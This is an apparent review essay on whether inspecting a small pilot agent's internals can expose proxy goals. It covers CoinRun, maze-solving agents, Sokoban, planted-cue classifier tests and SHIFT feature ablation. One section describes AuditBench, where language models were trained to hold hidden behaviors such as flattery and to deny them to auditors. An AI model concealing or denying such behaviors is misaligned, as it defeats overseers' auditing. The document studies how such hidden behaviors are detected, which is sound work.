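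The background shape that the agent mistook for a coin in 2020 was next to a wall, and the single coin direction was gone when Koch and colleagues repeated the analysis with moved coins. This suggests that some of the credit that seemed to go to the coin may have belonged to the end of the level. But the version difference and the reselected directions could also explain the missing coin direction, so this remains a conjecture.

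The 2020 team's inspection found both the coin and the wall as cues. "Long left-facing wall" was one of the 16 directions they labeled in the third layer, and they wrote that coins and long walls occur together. They used this fact to explain the odd signs but did not ask which cue the agent would follow if the two appeared separately, and nobody had tested one against the other.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

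Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had already warned about this kind of inference in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that matter to a network's output. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

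Atrey and colleagues' main example was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known claim, agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. In one of their saliency maps, the area around the tunnel was bright. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. The researchers mirrored the bricks alone, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together. The pattern did not carry over in either case, so the original map was not bright because of tunnels in general.

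They made these changes with ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly. Most saliency methods change pixels instead, for example by blurring or graying out a patch. This produces images that the game could never draw, and a network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it plays.

Changing the game state may affect more than the researcher intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. Koch and colleagues made one when they repeated the attribution analysis, because they moved the coin and removed the speed squares at the same time.

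*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists some requirements for good counterfactuals for image classifiers. The altered image should still look like real data, ideally only one concept should change, and a set of such images should together cover all the features the model uses. These requirements can conflict, which makes good counterfactuals hard to produce for photographs. A designer with a level generator has an easier task, since the generator can draw the same level with only the coin moved.

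### Planted cues in image classifiers

CoinRun is a single case, so it cannot show how often inspection misses a proxy. To measure that, researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and test whether an explanation method finds it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. To check that a model relied on this cue, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had carried the cue in training. They kept models whose predictions switched more than 85% of the time and compared them with normal models whose predictions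 switched less than 10% of the time.

When the tag was in the image, heat maps highlighted it both for models that relied on it and for normal models. For the dog classifier, Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely the integrated-gradients maps matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The score was 0.79 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.77 for the one that did not. A designer could hardly tell from such a map whether the model used the tag. The methods also had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

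To represent a designer who doesn't know about the tag, they compared tag models with normal models on images without it. For integrated gradients, the similarity between the two models' maps ranged from 0.35 to 0.39, depending on the dataset. They concluded that the methods would not reveal an unknown tag. This is questionable, because by their own rule of thumb such scores mean only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. However, a designer usually has only one model and nothing to compare it with, and a map of an image without a tag cannot point to the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares models with and without a planted shortcut, concludes more mildly that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

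Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Participants who saw only the model's predictions gave models that relied on a planted cue a median rating of 4, whether or not they had been warned about such cues. Explanations lowered the median to 3 among people who had not been warned, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. The only group that rejected these models, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept chosen by the user affects the model's output, so they had to know what to test for.

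The test without the cue is harder than a pilot inspection would be in one respect, because the inspector saw only images without the tag. The designer of a pilot has the training environment, where the proxy feature is present. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, show that access to the training data can help. They trained a classifier to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training images of sheep. When tested on images without the square, the classifier often mistook sheep for cows. A standard heat map of one such mistake highlighted the sheep, which would not help an inspector identify the missing square.

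Bacha and George then looked for the training images that had most influenced the prediction. For each training image, they computed how its loss would change with small changes to the network's parameters, and measured how closely this matched the same quantity for the test image. The most influential images showed sheep with the red square. They then computed how much the match depended on each pixel in those images, and found that it depended heavily on the square. The method gave the square more weight as they added it to a larger share of the training images.

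The result is encouraging, but a red square in the corner is easy to recognize as out of place. In CoinRun, the same method would presumably lead back to training images that contain both the coin and the end wall, which are the source of the ambiguity.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for shortcuts that nobody has named. It collects images that a model assigns to the same class, some correctly and some wrongly. If a model labels both a waterbird on a lake and a land bird on a lake as waterbirds, the two images probably share whatever misled it. The method learns a small set of directions in the model's activations that is enough to reproduce the shared prediction. In this example, those directions should capture the water.

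This works without anyone suspecting that water matters, but it requires images in which the shortcut causes errors. If every waterbird in the data is on water and every land bird is on land, relying on the background never leads to a wrong answer. CoinRun's standard levels are similar because the coin is always at the end. The published agent rarely failed on them, and never because the coin was somewhere else. The method was designed for classifiers, but any method that learns from a model's mistakes would have the same problem with a proxy that is perfect in training.

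Planted-cue tests in which the shortcut is either present or absent also have a weakness: they show whether a method detects the shortcut, but not whether it can measure how much the model depends on it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) and a study of skin-cancer classifiers address this in different ways. *Hide and Seek* trains a separate classifier for each of 11 shortcut rates, adding a colored block to between 0% and 100% of the training images. As the rate rises, the classifier relies less on the real content of the images, so a good method should assign that content less importance.

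The other study, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), checks four explanation methods against control classifiers with known target concepts. The researchers matched the images for these controls so that the target concept was less correlated with the others. They point out that the controls therefore barely test a method's main weakness, which appears when concepts are correlated, as they were in the data for the real melanoma classifiers. The equivalent in CoinRun would be to validate a method on an agent trained with scattered coins and then trust it on one that had always seen the coin beside the wall.

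### Planted and natural behavior in language models

Tests on language models suggest that planted behavior is also easier to find than behavior that arises by itself. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, and trained many of them to deny it. An automated investigator then tried to find the behavior in each model. Tools that inspect the model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and read its answers. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behavior.

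In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest test so far on behavior that nobody had planted. They sampled 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and had an AI model pick out unexpected behavior. An AI agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

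The researchers used these edits to test three tools for reading a model's activations: a sparse autoencoder and two tools that described activations in ordinary language. A second AI agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behavior. It could use one of the tools up to five times. An edit counted as changing the behavior if the behavior's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15 points.

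None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. This was true of predictors from three companies, even after another AI model had spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings. The tools did affect the predictions, but the cases where they misled the predictors offset the cases where they helped. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behavior, but rarely connected them. One of the language-based tools explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

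The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests with implanted behavior. Karvonen and colleagues say the difference arises because implanted behavior often leaves a foreign trace, such as a secret word that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the prompt, while the cause of a natural behavior is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The CoinRun wall is much closer to the natural case. It is in plain view at the end of every level, and a competent agent has good reason to detect walls, so finding a wall detector in the network would not look suspicious.

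Karvonen and colleagues' result does not apply to ablation, because they did not let the predictor change the model's activations. Doing so would have come close to running the experiment itself. They also kept only behavior whose cause a clean edit to the prompt could expose.

### Suspected and unsuspected cues

In both Adebayo and colleagues' and Karvonen and colleagues' tests, editing the input gave the correct answer. This suggests that once a designer suspects a particular cue, the direct way to check it is to change the cue and watch the model. An explanation would add little to that check and would be useful only for suggesting which cue to change.

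The evidence for that use is weak so far. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which researchers had used one of the tools to explain a language model's behavior. In each case, an AI model could guess the explanation from a description of the behavior alone. This is a small sample, and every case began with behavior that someone had already noticed, whereas a pilot agent may show no odd behavior to start from.

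Inspection could still help a designer by providing a list of features to test separately. The 16 directions that the CoinRun team labeled form 120 pairs. In many of these pairs, one feature already appears without the other in ordinary play, but the coin and the long wall at the end always appear together. A designer who went through the pairs could have generated levels with the coin away from the wall and run the finished agent on them, using very little compute compared with training. That test would have exposed the failure even though the policy's actual proxy, "move right", was not on the list of visible objects.

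## Representations of target location in maze-solving agents

Researchers found channels in a maze-solving agent that mark where the target is. To test whether the agent's behavior depended on these channels, they edited them and were able to redirect the agent. Yet the agent often ignored the target and went elsewhere. The CoinRun team labeled a coin feature but never ran this test on it.

The agent comes from the cheese-maze experiments of Langosco and colleagues, who trained 15 versions, varying the region at the top right of the maze where the cheese could appear from a single square to 15 × 15. Location remained a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, mainly studied the version trained with a 5 × 5 region, a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional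 layers. It was not a pilot for a larger run, and they chose it because they knew it misgeneralized. Their work therefore tests whether inspection can explain a known failure, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

### When the agent goes to the cheese

When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top right corner, and in a few mazes does neither. To find out what determines this, Mini and colleagues ran the agent on 10,000 random mazes and looked for the decision square in each, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. They dropped mazes that had no such square or had the cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

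They then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Three distances proved useful:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

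The predictions were right for 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese would have been right for 71.4%, so the regression made about 38% fewer errors. All three weights were negative, meaning that the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the distances was longer. Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered accuracy the most, to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

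Mini and colleagues highlighted the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. An agent that has learned to reach cheese quickly should respond to the number of steps, not to how close the cheese looks. But the evidence that straight-line distance affects the agent's behavior is weak, because the two distances tend to be correlated. When the researchers repeated the regression on 13 versions of the agent, the weight for straight-line distance was zero in three and positive in one. They were more cautious about this factor than about the number of steps.

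They concluded that the agent pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one. A single rule could produce much the same behavior: head for the top right, and go to the cheese once it is close. This rule would work well in training, whereas "go to the corner" alone would not, because the cheese could be on any free square in the region. Under either description, the agent's choice depends on how far the cheese is from the corner, which was never more than a few squares in training.

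The size of the region also affected how strongly the agents pursued cheese. Turner, who supervised the project, found that the agent trained with the cheese always in one square never went out of its way to reach it, and the agent trained with a 2 × 2 region rarely did.

### The channels that track the cheese

The network has a layer about halfway through with 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and looked at how the grids changed. In 11 of the channels, the positive activations followed the cheese.

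The work first appeared in a blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. The post describes how Grietzer found the first of these channels, number 55, by looking through the channels that changed when the cheese was removed. Setting the whole channel to zero made the agent slightly but reliably less inclined to seek the cheese, with no other visible effect.

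To test whether the 11 channels affect behavior through the cheese's location, the researchers recorded the channels' activations in one maze and inserted them while the agent was processing a second maze with different walls. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should not change the agent's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the agent should act as if the cheese were where it is in the first maze.

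Across 200 mazes, copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

A second measurement gave a weaker result. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random from the same layer.

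| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a clearly larger effect when the cheese's location differed. But they also had a larger effect than the other channels when the location was the same, which should not happen if they carry only the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues acknowledged that these figures were weaker than they had expected. They suggested that they had happened to select channels with large effects in general, and that averaging over all squares can hide big changes at a few important ones. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, but the channels probably carry other information too.

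### Steering with one activation

If the later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, inserting a false location should redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in that channel to 5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation.

They measured this control with a score for each target square. Suppose the shortest path to the square takes *t* steps, and the policy gives the correct action at step *i* a probability *p*ᵢ. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

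score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

Taking the *t*-th root keeps distant squares from scoring lower just because the path to them is longer. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695.

Neither edit gave dependable control over the whole maze. For a square ten steps away, a score of 0.647 means the agent has about a 1.3% chance of getting there without a wrong turn (0.647¹⁰), and a score of 0.695 means about 2.6%. Its chance of getting there eventually is higher, because it can still arrive after a wrong turn.

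The edits controlled the agent best near the path from the starting square to the top right corner, where the agent tended to go anyway. They raised the average score at every distance from this path, but farther away they were often too weak to overcome the agent's usual preference.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues inferred that the network has other, undiscovered ways of locating cheese, much as the CoinRun agent could still detect buzzsaws after being edited to ignore them. They also could not say how the later layers use the 11 channels. According to the blog post, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seemed to influence the agent only in certain parts of the maze.

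### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also edited the whole layer at once. To compute what they called a cheese vector, they ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the agent at the starting square both times. If *A* stands for the layer's activations, then

cheese vector = *A*(maze with cheese) − *A*(maze without cheese)

In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every step as the agent moved through the maze greatly reduced the probability that it would turn toward the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector did not similarly increase that probability.

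Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector stops the agent from seeing cheese at one particular place. This would explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the agent can already see the cheese. It also fits the findings that a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, and that subtracting the vector often had exactly the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image. The effects differed in a few mazes, so the explanation is incomplete. If it is roughly right, the vector changes what the agent perceives and reveals little about what it prefers.

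Turner built the top-right vector in a similar way. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was drawn more strongly to the top right when a path led all the way to the corner. Turner added such a path to a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the edited one. Adding the difference to the agent's activations made it more likely to head for the corner. The vector often worked in other mazes, and the team could combine it with the cheese vector to make the agent ignore the cheese and go to the corner. But subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

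Mini and colleagues think the top-right vector raises the priority the network gives to reaching the corner. However, the two mazes used to compute it differ only in their walls, so it may instead represent an open path to the corner. Subtracting it in a maze with no such path would then remove nothing, just as adding the cheese vector gives the agent no new information. This explanation is only a guess, but because it is possible, the top-right vector is not clear evidence of a preference either.

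Turner predicted with 80% confidence that the cheese vector would also work on at least seven of the other 14 versions of the agent. It worked on all those that ever went out of their way for cheese, although the result for the 2 × 2 version was ambiguous. This is encouraging for the pilot proposal because separately trained agents seem to have represented the cheese in a similar way. But all the versions had the same architecture and length of training, so the result does not show whether a small pilot would represent the cheese in the same way as a larger run would.

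### Knowing where the cheese is and pursuing it

The blog post presented channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations". A commenter objected that the channel might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief regardless of what the agent wants.

The team replied that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivations on their own. They used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that draws the agent toward a particular place, normally the cheese's location. They added that the various cheese channels seem to encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions, which would make them more than copies of one map. The commenter accepted that editing beliefs can redirect this agent, but doubted that it would reliably control an agent that makes complicated plans.

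I think the objection is right for someone inspecting a pilot. The experiments show that the channels respond to the cheese and affect the agent's actions, but the inspector can't tell from this what the agent will do when the cheese competes with something else. A feature can also guide behavior because the agent avoids the object, as with the CoinRun agent, which depended on its buzzsaw feature to stay alive.

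The copying experiments show that the network can have a cheese location available without acting on it. When Mini and colleagues inserted cheese-channel activations from a maze with the cheese near the top right, the agent went to that location. When the activations came from a maze with the cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually headed for the top right anyway.

An inspector with only the training mazes could find the 11 channels, show that editing them redirects the agent, and reasonably report that the agent had learned to seek cheese. The report would omit the agent's attraction to the corner, which caused many of its failures. This attraction is also harder to find by the same method, which involves searching for activations that move when the target moves, because a tendency to go up and right need not have a moving target. Mini and colleagues identified channels for the cheese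 but none for the corner.

The agent's behavior at the decision squares is better evidence of what it pursues, because there it has to choose between the cheese and the corner. But someone has to think of this test first, as with moving the coin in CoinRun.

### Channels that give directions

A later project on the same agent started with the last convolutional layer. The researcher made two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese led up in one and right in the other, and looked for channels whose activations differed. Channel 121 had a high total activation when the route led up. In mazes with the cheese in the training region, a total above 30 meant that the route almost certainly led up.

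With the cheese outside the training region, a high total no longer meant that the cheese was upward, but the agent still went up about 95% of the time. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for moving right. At decision squares where this channel's total was above 30, the agent went right in 98% of cases, whether the cheese was inside or outside the region. Going right led toward the cheese every time when it was inside, but when it was outside, the agent went right toward the cheese in only 33% of cases and toward the corner in 65%.

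The later layers therefore seem to respond to these channels in the same way in both settings, but the channels sometimes encode the route to the corner instead of the route to the cheese. An inspector who labeled channel 121 from training mazes would probably write "the cheese is up". As with the coin feature in CoinRun, the label would fit every training example but misdescribe what the channel does outside training.

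The researcher also ablated channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. Setting the channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This confirms that the channel pushes the agent upward. It is weaker evidence that the channel causes misgeneralization, because the agent starts in the bottom left and seldom needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so weakening any upward push should help in these mazes.

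Other channels carry directions too. When the researcher set 16 of the most relevant ones to zero in one maze, the agent's action probabilities changed a lot, but the agent would still have gone to the cheese. It is still unexplained why the channels point to the corner when the cheese is far away.

### Agents with several targets

Agents with only one kind of target may be the only ones that have a single set of channels that follows the target. The Heist agent described earlier, which collects keys on the way to a gem, used the same channels for every object, but at different strengths.

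The researcher tested this by adding one constant to every activation in a layer. The test maze had four arms with an object in each, and no locks. The unmodified agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 throughout a late convolutional layer made it choose the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time.

A possible explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. They rise toward zero as the agent collects the objects there, so raising all of them makes them resemble the activations from a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone. In a related test, setting the activations in part of the maze to zero made the agent avoid that part, whichever object was in it. The explanation does not account for the red key, since lowering the activations should not make them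 resemble those from a later stage.

The researcher's sparse autoencoders (five for each of two layers) did not separate the objects either, although they reproduced the activations well enough for the agent to play almost as before. A single sparse feature could redirect the agent to different objects, depending on how strongly the researcher activated it. Most of the successful edits used values far above the normal range, so they may be weak evidence of how the agent ordinarily chooses. Still, an inspector looking for a dedicated gem feature would probably not have found one.

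The Heist agent also shows that knowing which objects a network represents is not enough to predict which one the agent will go to first. Its network distinguished all four objects. In training, the agent had to collect the blue key first to open the way to the others. It kept this order in the test maze, where there were no locks and it could have gone straight to the gem.

Attempts to read the goal itself have had less success. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The researcher trained probes to predict the agent's current goal from its activations. These probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the game observation, because the situation usually made the goal obvious. Adding the probes'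 directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

The researcher concluded that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. That may be too strong, since the probes could only find goals that the researcher had thought of and that the network encoded linearly. But the comparison with the raw observation is a useful safeguard, because without it the probes' high accuracy would have looked like evidence that the agent had an internal goal.

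Changing the weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on single tasks, such as hunting cows, and transferred some of the changed weights back to the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned copy at the task. But this method gives the agent a goal the researcher chose, and does not reveal the goal it had before.

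### Reading plans in Sokoban

Research on Sokoban agents comes closer to showing what an agent is pursuing, because researchers could read the agent's future moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes a three-step test. The researchers first used probes to predict where the agent would move and push boxes, and compared these probes with ones that saw only the game board. They then watched the predicted moves form plans and change when a route was blocked. Finally, they edited the plans to see whether the agent would follow the new ones.

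The probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, which was not the case in Craftax. Finally, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's activations to mark the short route as one it would never take and to direct it toward the long one. Editing the network's final layer this way made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits with random vectors of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

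Taufeeque and colleagues found two kinds of representation in one Sokoban network. Eight channels mainly mark the locations of targets, boxes and the player, similar to the maze agent's cheese channels. The path channels hold the planned moves, and only they show which target the agent intends to push a box to.

They also argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a model that learns to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. They cite the harmless path-length proxy described earlier as evidence that its learned values can differ from the reward. But the agent still tries to push the boxes onto the targets, as its designers intended, so the study does not show that reading plans can expose a proxy for the goal itself.

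Even a perfectly readable plan describes only what the agent will do in one level. In an ordinary CoinRun level, the same path leads to the coin and the end wall, so the plan would look the same whichever one the agent was pursuing.

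## Ablating spurious features in language-model classifiers

In CoinRun, the training levels didn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end wall. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) created the same problem for text classifiers by training them on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They then found and removed the classifiers' gender-related features, after which the classifiers sorted biographies by profession. This required no labeled examples of male nurses or female professors.

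Marks and colleagues call the method SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. A designer could inspect a pilot in much the same way, although their classifiers were not pilots for a larger run.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, *x*. A single number in the list is seldom interpretable, because it usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder instead writes *x* in terms of the *n* directions in its dictionary:

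*x* = *f*₁(*x*)*v*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*v*₂ + … + *f*ₙ(*x*)*v*ₙ + *b* + *ε*(*x*)

Each direction *v*ᵢ is a sparse feature, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly it is active. These strengths are never negative, and most are zero. The vector *b* is the same for every input, and *ε*(*x*) is the error, the part of *x* that the autoencoder does not reproduce.

For Pythia-70M, the smaller of their two language models, Marks and colleagues computed the strengths and the reconstruction *x̂* as follows:

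*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*W*₁(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f*(*x*) + *b*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of *W*₂ are the directions *v*ᵢ, each with length 1. Training adjusts the two matrices and the vectors *b* and *c* to minimize

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x*) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*))

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes active features. To see why the second term produces zeros, suppose *x* is *a* times a single direction, and ignore *b*. The loss is then (*f* − *a*)² + *λf*, which is smallest at *f* = *a* − *λ*/2, or at zero if *a* is less than *λ*/2. The penalty therefore removes weak features and makes strong ones slightly too small. The directions must have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

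The Pythia dictionaries had 64 times as many features as *x* has entries, and were trained on about 2 billion tokens of general text. In the layer the Pythia classifier used, an average of 61 features were active at a time, and the reconstruction accounted for 88% of the variance in the activations.

To ablate a feature, researchers set its strength to zero and leave everything else alone, including the error:

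*x*′ = *x* − *f*ᵢ(*x*)*v*ᵢ

Ablating these features is a narrower change than the weight edit in CoinRun, which removed everything along a chosen direction. Any information about gender that the autoencoder encoded in other features, or left in its reconstruction error, stays in the model.

### The four steps of SHIFT

SHIFT starts with a trained classifier, its training data, and sparse autoencoders for the underlying language model.

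1. Rank the sparse features by how much the classifier relies on them to get the training labels right.
2. Have a person inspect each of the top features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features that the person judged irrelevant.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still ablated.

For the ranking, let *C*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label *y*. The loss is *m* = −log *C*(*y*|*x*), and the effect of a feature is

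effect = *m*(with the feature set to zero) − *m*(as normal)

A large positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature. Computing this separately for every feature would take far too long, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients to approximate all the effects at once. They added up each feature's effects over the tokens in a biography, averaged the totals over many biographies, and kept the features whose average was above a threshold.

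The ranking can't separate gender from profession, since both predict every label in the training data. The person in the second step has to distinguish them by looking at the passages that activate each feature most strongly. These passages come from a large collection of general text, which includes male nurses and women in other professions. The CoinRun team had no comparable outside data, because all their images came from the game.

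Retraining in the fourth step looks risky because gender still predicts every label. If the classifier could still get enough information about gender, retraining would restore the bias.

### The Bias in Bios experiment

Bias in Bios is a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained on an ambiguous set that contained only male professors and female nurses, and tested on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

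They built classifiers from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which have about 70 million and 2 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged one layer's activations over all the tokens in each biography and trained a linear classifier on the averages, leaving the language model unchanged. For Pythia, they chose the layer with the best accuracy on the ambiguous data. Many Gemma layers did equally well on those data, so they used the balanced set to pick the layer that generalized worst, which left the most room for improvement.

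The ranking produced 67 features for Pythia, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, and 46 for Gemma, of which they judged 43 irrelevant. Many of the Pythia features detected gendered pronouns or names, while a few responded to text about nursing or academia.

The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so it should be about 50% for an unbiased classifier. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

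| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
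| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The concept bottleneck classifier's only inputs are scores for how closely a biography's representation matches each of a set of concepts. For the two rows that mention gender labels, the researchers used the balanced set to choose what to ablate, an advantage SHIFT does not have.

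These accuracies also show how often a classifier followed profession when the two cues conflicted, which is the counterpart of moving the coin. The cues conflict in half of the balanced set, namely for male nurses and female professors. Let *p* be profession accuracy, *g* gender accuracy, and *d* the share of conflicts in which the classifier follows profession. Where the cues agree, each answer counts the same toward both accuracies, so the difference comes entirely from the conflicts:

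*p* − *g* = ½*d* − ½(1 − *d*) = *d* − ½

So *d* = ½ + *p* − *g*. By this measure, the original Pythia classifier followed profession in 24.5% of conflicts and the original Gemma classifier in 35.8%. After SHIFT and retraining, the figures rose to 91.1% and 92.6%.

Retraining did not restore the bias. Gender accuracy stayed close to 50% for both models, so the ablation had removed most of the information about gender that a linear classifier could use. The Gemma classifier needed retraining because ablating 43 of the 46 features had also made it worse at recognizing professions.

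The choice of sparse features mattered too. Ablating random features had almost no effect, and Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used gender labels to choose neurons, ablation worked poorly, since the neurons most involved in predicting gender also helped predict profession.

### Whether the task is too easy

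A critic later argued that Bias in Bios is too simple to show that sparse autoencoders are useful, because a few words such as "she" and "his" reveal a person's gender. Ten of the 55 features ablated in Pythia belong to the embedding layer, which represents each token before the model uses its context. Ablating only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were ablated. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already reported similar accuracies of 86% for ablating the embedding features alone and 84% for ablating the rest.

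The critic also solved the task without a sparse autoencoder, by deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary linear classifier on layer 1 of Pythia. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group, about as good as SHIFT with retraining. The result depends somewhat on the layer, since the same approach reached only 86.5% on layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used. With a different language model, however, a classifier trained on only the embeddings reached 92.7% after the gendered words were deleted.

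Marks agreed with the main criticism, but in his reply he separated whether a method works as intended from whether it beats simpler ones. SHIFT could have failed by leaving enough information about gender for the classifier to relearn the bias. The experiment showed that this didn't happen, although SHIFT did no better than deleting words.

Marks was wary of the argument that SHIFT would still work on harder tasks where deleting words fails, because it may have succeeded here only by doing the equivalent of deleting gendered words. If so, it would fail wherever deletion does. He regarded the results without embedding features as very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally. The Gemma experiment used no embedding features, but a feature in a later layer can still respond mainly to the word "she".

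### Exposing an unnoticed correlation

Marks also noted that SHIFT can expose a spurious correlation that nobody has noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing which ones to delete. He called this a more minor point, but it is the main reason to inspect a pilot agent.

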